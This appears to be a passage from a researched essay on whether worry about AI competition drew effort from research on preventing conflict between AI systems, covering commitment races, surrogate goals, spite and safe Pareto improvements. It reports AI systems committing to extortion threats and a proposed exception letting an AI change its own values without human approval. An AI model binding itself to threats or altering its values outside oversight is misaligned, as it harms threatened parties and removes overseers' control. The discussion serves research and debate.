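Hanson's historical claim is also hard to test, since there has never been a world government. Competition has replaced many failing states, but often through conquest, which could be ruinous with much more powerful weapons than those of the past. A singleton might let regions compete peacefully under common rules, much as companies compete under a country's laws. That competition would replace a decaying region but not a decaying singleton, which is the case that worries Hanson.

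### Defence without a common ruler

If defence were easy enough, people could protect what they value without giving anyone power over the whole world. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, have promoted technologies that make people harder to attack, such as secure software and protection against disease. They favour spreading these technologies among many owners, so that no single failure or tyrant could bring everything down.

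Scher and colleagues think this won't be enough against superintelligence. Some attacks may always be easier to carry out than to defend against, and they suggest biological weapons as a possible example. In other cases, defence might eventually succeed but come too late. Suppose one AI could repair every weakness in a country's power grid in two years, while another could find and exploit one weakness in a week. The grid would be in danger for most of those two years. A superintelligence might also invent kinds of attack that nobody had prepared for.

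Their reply is strongest against the idea that defence alone would make an unrestricted race safe. Better defences would still make almost any treaty easier to keep. A country that could survive a rival's cheating for a year would have time to respond and less reason to cheat first.

Defence helps less with ordinary economic competition. A country that can keep out any army can still lose its industries to cheaper producers abroad, unless it also gives up much of its trade. A company that lets its staff go home at five can't use secure software to keep customers from choosing a rival that never closes. The company needs a law that applies to both it and its rival, and within one country a government can already pass one.

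## Did the focus on competition draw effort away from preventing AI conflict?

Besides restraining rivals with treaties and laws, people could try to build AI systems that are good at settling disputes without fighting. Work on this, known as *conflict-reduction research*, has stayed a small part of AI safety, and the fear of competition may be one reason. Someone who expects rivalry to erode human values even in peacetime has less reason to help rivals keep the peace and more reason to want fewer rivals. If many researchers and donors thought this way, the argument about competition drew effort away from preventing AI conflict, but the evidence that this happened is weaker than the reasoning makes it seem.

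### A programme that grew out of the study of war

Two works from 2020 set out much of the programme. Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (January 2020) listed open questions about how to stop powerful AI systems, or people equipped with them, from fighting, extorting one another or wasting what they could have shared. It came from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works mainly on preventing AI from causing suffering on an enormous scale. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (December 2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues urged AI researchers in general to study how machines and people can reach arrangements that leave them all better off.

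Both works build on Fearon's and Powell's explanations of war, in which rational leaders fight because they can't trust each other's promises or can't agree on who would win. Machines might do better on promises, because others can read a program's code. Suppose the two prisoners from the prisoner's dilemma, A and B, each hand the decision to a program that can read the other's program. A's program stays silent if B's is identical to it, and testifies otherwise. B gets −1 by submitting the same program and at best −2 by submitting any other, so B submits the same one and both stay silent. Clifton takes this solution from the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz and points out that it also requires each side to verify that the program it has read controls what the other side does.

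Machines might also settle arguments about strength by simulating a war. In the dispute over a territory worth 100, war gave A 40 on average and B 20. If both sides trusted a simulator in which A won 60 percent of the time, they could run it once and give the winner the whole territory. A would then expect 60 and B 40, because both would avoid the losses of war. This works only if the two sides can also make binding promises, since the loser has to honour the result.

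The ability to make binding promises also creates a danger. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel will win, since only the other can now swerve. Each driver therefore has a reason to do this as early as possible, but if both do it at once, they crash. An AI could similarly rush to bind itself to a threat. Clifton suggests that it more carefully commit to carrying out the threat only if the other side refuses a particular split of the prize. This prevents conflict if both sides have the same split in mind.

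Another proposal in the agenda, the *surrogate goal*, would make threats less harmful. Suppose an AI runs a factory that a rival might threaten to destroy. Its makers could design it to treat some harmless event, such as the rival running a simulation of clouds, as being as bad as losing the factory. If the harmless threat is slightly easier to carry out, the rival will make that one instead. The AI gives in as often as before, so the rival has no reason to object. If the rival carries out the threat, the factory survives.

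These proposals help rivals coexist without a ruler above them, but they could also backfire. Clifton notes that the law doesn't usually let people arrange to be locked up if they fail to carry out a threat, whereas an AI that could commit itself to anything could commit itself to carrying out extortion threats. Dafoe and colleagues similarly warn that some skills needed for cooperation are close to those needed for coercion.

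### Why friendly systems might still fight

Much work on AI safety aims to make a system do what its owners want. Torges argued in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021) that this wouldn't be enough to prevent conflict. He gave the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the American and Soviet governments came close to starting a nuclear war even though both would have regarded it as a catastrophe, and probably as worse than complete surrender.

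Greater intelligence might not have removed the danger, because a dispute can have several reasonable settlements. Suppose one deal is worth 9 to A and 3 to B, while another is worth 5 to each. A prefers the first because its total is larger, and B prefers the second because it is equal. Neither is mistaken, but if each has committed itself to rejecting deals it considers unfair, so that others can't exploit it, they may end up with no deal. They could ask cleverer successors to pick a rule for choosing between the deals, but each possible rule favours one side, so the successors would have to bargain over which rule to use.

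Torges thinks this is most likely to go wrong when developers train their systems separately. He compares AI systems to people from different cultures, who bring different ideas of fairness to the same game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In a study he cites, Western students offered 42 to 48 percent on average, while average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent.

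A small experiment shows that AI systems trained in incompatible ways can fail to coordinate even when their interests don't conflict. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to pull over to the left, as drivers do in India. Each rule is sensible on its own, but the trained pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies. The researchers created the incompatibility deliberately, so the result is little evidence of how often it would arise by accident.

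Torges says developers could deal with this by making their systems compatible, for example by training them against one another or agreeing on a procedure for serious disputes. Or they could build one joint system, which would leave no separate AI systems to bargain. He thinks developers should try to settle the matter themselves because agreement is easier while they don't yet know which arrangement would favour them.

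He leans towards the joint system, partly because it would also end the race between its developers. Its owners would still have disagreements, which they would have to settle inside a single project. He expects many developers to choose compatible systems anyway, since merging two organisations is expensive, and he knew of no rivals that had merged to solve a coordination problem.

If every developer joined, the joint system might be close to a singleton. Torges arrived at the idea of a joint system mainly by thinking about how to prevent war, so favoring a singleton is poor evidence that someone has neglected conflict.

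### What writers on competition proposed

The best evidence for displacement is the list of remedies that writers on competition recommended:

| Work | Main remedy | What it offers rivals who have to bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom on the singleton | One decision-making power at the top | A shared moral code, as one form a singleton could take |
| Alexander, "Meditations on Moloch" | A Gardener that no rival can challenge | Little, since he expects institutions to fall into traps with one another |
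| Critch on the production web | Less competitive pressure on all firms at once | A call for more research on how companies and countries can reach agreements |
| Kulveit and colleagues on gradual disempowerment | Monitoring, human oversight and taxes on AI income | AI delegates that argue for people's interests |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | A worldwide halt to work on superintelligence | Inspections, and penalties for outsiders |

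Apart from Critch's call, these remedies mostly remove the rivals, put them under a higher authority or limit what they may build. Bueno de Mesquita, explaining his race model in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, also looks to policies that would change firms' incentives. None of these writers' main remedies is a way to make two AI systems' ideas of a fair deal compatible or to make threats less harmful.

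The examples have a similar bias. Alexander's fourteen traps include an arms race but no war that began because negotiations failed. Hammond and colleagues observe that a 2023 survey of catastrophic AI risks by Hendrycks and others discusses interactions between many agents largely in evolutionary terms, and mostly considers pressure on firms and states. A reader who knew only these works could easily think of rivalry as a gradual harm and overlook the danger that it could suddenly turn into conflict.

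The two literatures can even lead to opposite advice. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, the danger is lowest when no team knows how capable anyone is. In the theory of war, such ignorance is one of the main causes of fighting. Clifton argues in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that if both sides learned exactly how willing the other was to fight, they could make peaceful deals that uncertainty had ruled out. A government that relied on the race model alone might encourage secrecy between two companies, which could make war more likely if it extended to their countries' armies.

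But what a text recommended doesn't show what researchers would have done without it. Someone who read Alexander's essay and went to work on AI treaties might otherwise have become a bargaining theorist, or might have stayed in software. An omission can also be harmless, because a writer on slow pressures doesn't have to cover sudden wars. Better evidence would be a record of a donor turning down a bargaining project because the donor thought only a singleton could help, or interviews with people who considered this research and chose something else.

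### People who worked on both

If worrying about competition led people away from conflict, the two groups of authors should overlap little. In fact they overlap a great deal.

Allan Dafoe is the clearest case of someone who apparently worked on competition and AI conflict at the same time. His interview with 80,000 Hours, which covers competitive pressure to adopt new technology, introduces him as a founder of the Cooperative AI Foundation who had earlier studied conflict between great powers. He and his colleagues wrote the first draft of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* in August 2019. His essay on competition as a problem for AI governance came out in September 2020, before the paper was published.

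Other authors also contributed to work on both competition and conflict. Clifton took the term "open-source game theory", for the study of programs that can read one another's code, from a 2019 paper by Critch, who later wrote the story of the production web. Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Clifton are both co-authors of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Paul Christiano, who wrote about whether good agents can copy their rivals' strategies, gave substantial advice on a later agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk.

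Assadi covered both competition and conflict in one paper. The deposits and treaty bots he describes are ways to make promises credible, and his example of cheating software concerns what each side can find out about the other's weapons. The reading list for *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, includes Fearon's article on the causes of war as well as "Meditations on Moloch", *The Age of Em* and Bostrom's essay on the singleton.

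Worry about conflict, like worry about competition, could lead someone to favour a single dominant power. Clifton calls a unipolar outcome "prima facie preferable" for avoiding failures of cooperation, since one dominant actor would have nobody of similar strength to fight. He cautions that the benefit begins only once that actor has achieved dominance, and that scholars of international relations disagree about which distributions of power are safest.

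This overlap is strong evidence that the two approaches were not rival camps. It is weaker evidence about readers and donors, who may have taken the simpler message from a famous essay and never read a technical agenda.

The timing also doesn't suggest that work on competition displaced work on AI conflict. According to GovAI, the 2020 paper *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* led to a $15 million foundation to support work on cooperation, enough to pay ten researchers for ten years if each cost $150,000 a year. In the following years, Critch, Hendrycks and Kulveit published major works on competition, and the study of AI conflict also continued to grow. Interest in AI safety as a whole was rising, which could hide some displacement, but nothing suggests that work on conflict shrank because work on competition expanded.

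### Other reasons the field stayed small

Many early writers on AI risk expected one system to improve so quickly that no rival could keep up. Someone who believed this would have little interest in bargains between AI systems, with or without Alexander's essay. Suppose a donor thinks there is an 80 percent chance that one AI will quickly take over. Research on making AI friendly could matter either way, but research on bargaining between AI systems could matter only in the other 20 percent of cases, so it would have to be five times as useful in those cases to be an equally good investment. The same belief would also reduce interest in competition among AI systems, so it can't explain why competition received more attention than conflict.

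Another explanation is the priority researchers gave to alignment. Dafoe and colleagues compare alignment to "vertical" coordination, in which a person gives orders to a machine, and cooperation to "horizontal" coordination between parties whose interests all count. They say researchers who focus on the vertical kind pay relatively little attention to bargaining, trust and commitment. Hammond and colleagues add that making one AI safe is hard enough, and that there were few groups of advanced AI agents to study. These explanations don't mention the literature on competition, though researchers who complain of neglect would have had good reason to mention it if they thought it was to blame.

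Research habits in machine learning may have contributed. Dafoe and colleagues found that about 10 to 15 percent of machine learning's citations of multi-agent research went to work on situations of pure conflict, like chess and two-player poker, compared with 2 percent in economics. These games are convenient to study because their solutions are relatively easy to compute, but they are useless for studying bargaining because one player's gain is always the other's loss.

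Some people also expect very capable AI systems to solve the problem themselves, because they would have strong reasons to avoid wasteful wars and might inspect copies of one another or jointly build a successor that would honour a treaty. Clifton replies that early systems might be able to start a war before they could do any of this. Honesty also wouldn't help two systems that had already committed to incompatible demands. His reply makes the research worth doing, but it doesn't show that capable systems would usually fight, so a reasonable person could still give the subject low priority.

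The Center on Long-Term Risk's focus on extreme suffering may also have limited its audience. For someone who mainly fears extinction, war between AI systems is one of several ways it could happen. Threats matter more to someone who fears extreme suffering, because a threatener has a reason to pick whatever outcome its target would find most horrible. Relatively few people in AI safety make preventing such suffering their first priority, and the rest may have thought surrogate goals addressed a problem they weren't trying to solve.

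Belief in a fast takeover and the priority given to alignment seem to explain the lack of work on preventing AI conflict better than the focus on competition does. That focus may still have had a smaller effect, by giving people who already doubted that many powers could coexist another reason to stop thinking about how they might.

### Where competition and conflict meet

Newer work makes competition and conflict harder to separate. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome, among parties whose interests partly agree and partly clash, that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for another. This includes war, overfishing and a race to the bottom on legislation. By this definition, Alexander's fish farmers are in conflict even though nobody threatens anyone.

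In one set of tests, language models shared a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 percent of the time. In another experiment, from 2024, groups of AI agents played a repeated game over many generations, and later agents could inherit the strategies of successful earlier ones. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents started at around 70 percent and declined, and Gemini agents often cooperated less than 60 percent of the time. Cooperation can therefore survive selection, but the result can depend on which model the agents are built on.

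Competition could also produce AI systems that are more inclined to fight. Suppose two agents can each earn 10, but one spends 2 to destroy 5 of the other's earnings. The attacker ends up with 8 and the other with 5. If developers keep whichever agent earned more, they keep the spiteful one, even though it would have earned more in peace. If they instead keep every agent that earns at least 9, they keep peaceful pairs and discard the spiteful agent. Clifton therefore suggests identifying and removing kinds of training that reward spite, as long as this doesn't leave the agents unable to compete.

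Spite makes agreement harder. In the territory dispute, both sides preferred a split to war if it gave A between 40 and 80. If each side also gained half a point of satisfaction for every point the other lost, that range would shrink to between about 53 and 67. If each enjoyed the other's losses as much as its own gains, there would be no split that both preferred to war. The winners of a long competition could therefore find it almost impossible to agree on a peace that ordinary rivals would reach easily.

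Openness might disappear in the same way. Clifton considers AI systems that could build successors whose promises others could check, though building them would be slow and difficult. A system that took the time to do this might fall behind one that didn't. Competitors would then give up the ability to make peace, along with other valuable things, to stay ahead. Better bargaining theory wouldn't help unless something also reduced the pressure to compete.

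A more recent agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk concentrates on *safe Pareto improvements*. These are changes to the way parties bargain that leave all of them better off, or at least no worse off, whatever their original strategies were. If *p* stands for the parties' original strategies and *f*(*p*) for the changed ones, the condition is:

payoff to each party under *f*(*p*) ≥ payoff to that party under *p*, for every *p* in the set considered

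Suppose A and B are negotiating over whose values a powerful new AI will have. A demands half the influence. B demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 percent, so the result is disaster. Each could keep its demand but add a clause saying that if they clash and the other side has the same clause, both will try to seize control without using doomsday devices. That is still a bad outcome, but both prefer it to the original one, and they don't have to agree on what is fair. Surrogate goals and simulated wars work on the same principle.

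The clause could tempt A to demand more, since a clash would be less terrible. B might then refuse to take part. Requiring A to make the same demand it would have made if B had stayed out could reassure B. The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying which conditions of this kind are needed and how to check them.

It expects AI systems to use such clauses by default, but worries that people will rule them out by accident. For example, a company might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval, which is normally sensible. But if a war had killed everyone who could approve, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal that might limit further destruction. The Center proposes an exception for that case. It also plans to test whether current models recommend hasty commitments, and to explain the problem to AI companies. Competition could make conflict worse here too, because a company racing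 to release a model may have little time to address the problem.

Even a perfect safe Pareto improvement would not affect slow selection. The Center considers it an advantage that these methods can leave each side's bargaining power unchanged, because then neither side has to fear a worse deal. But the keepers could still lose their territory through a series of peaceful deals, because each deal would reflect how weak they had become.
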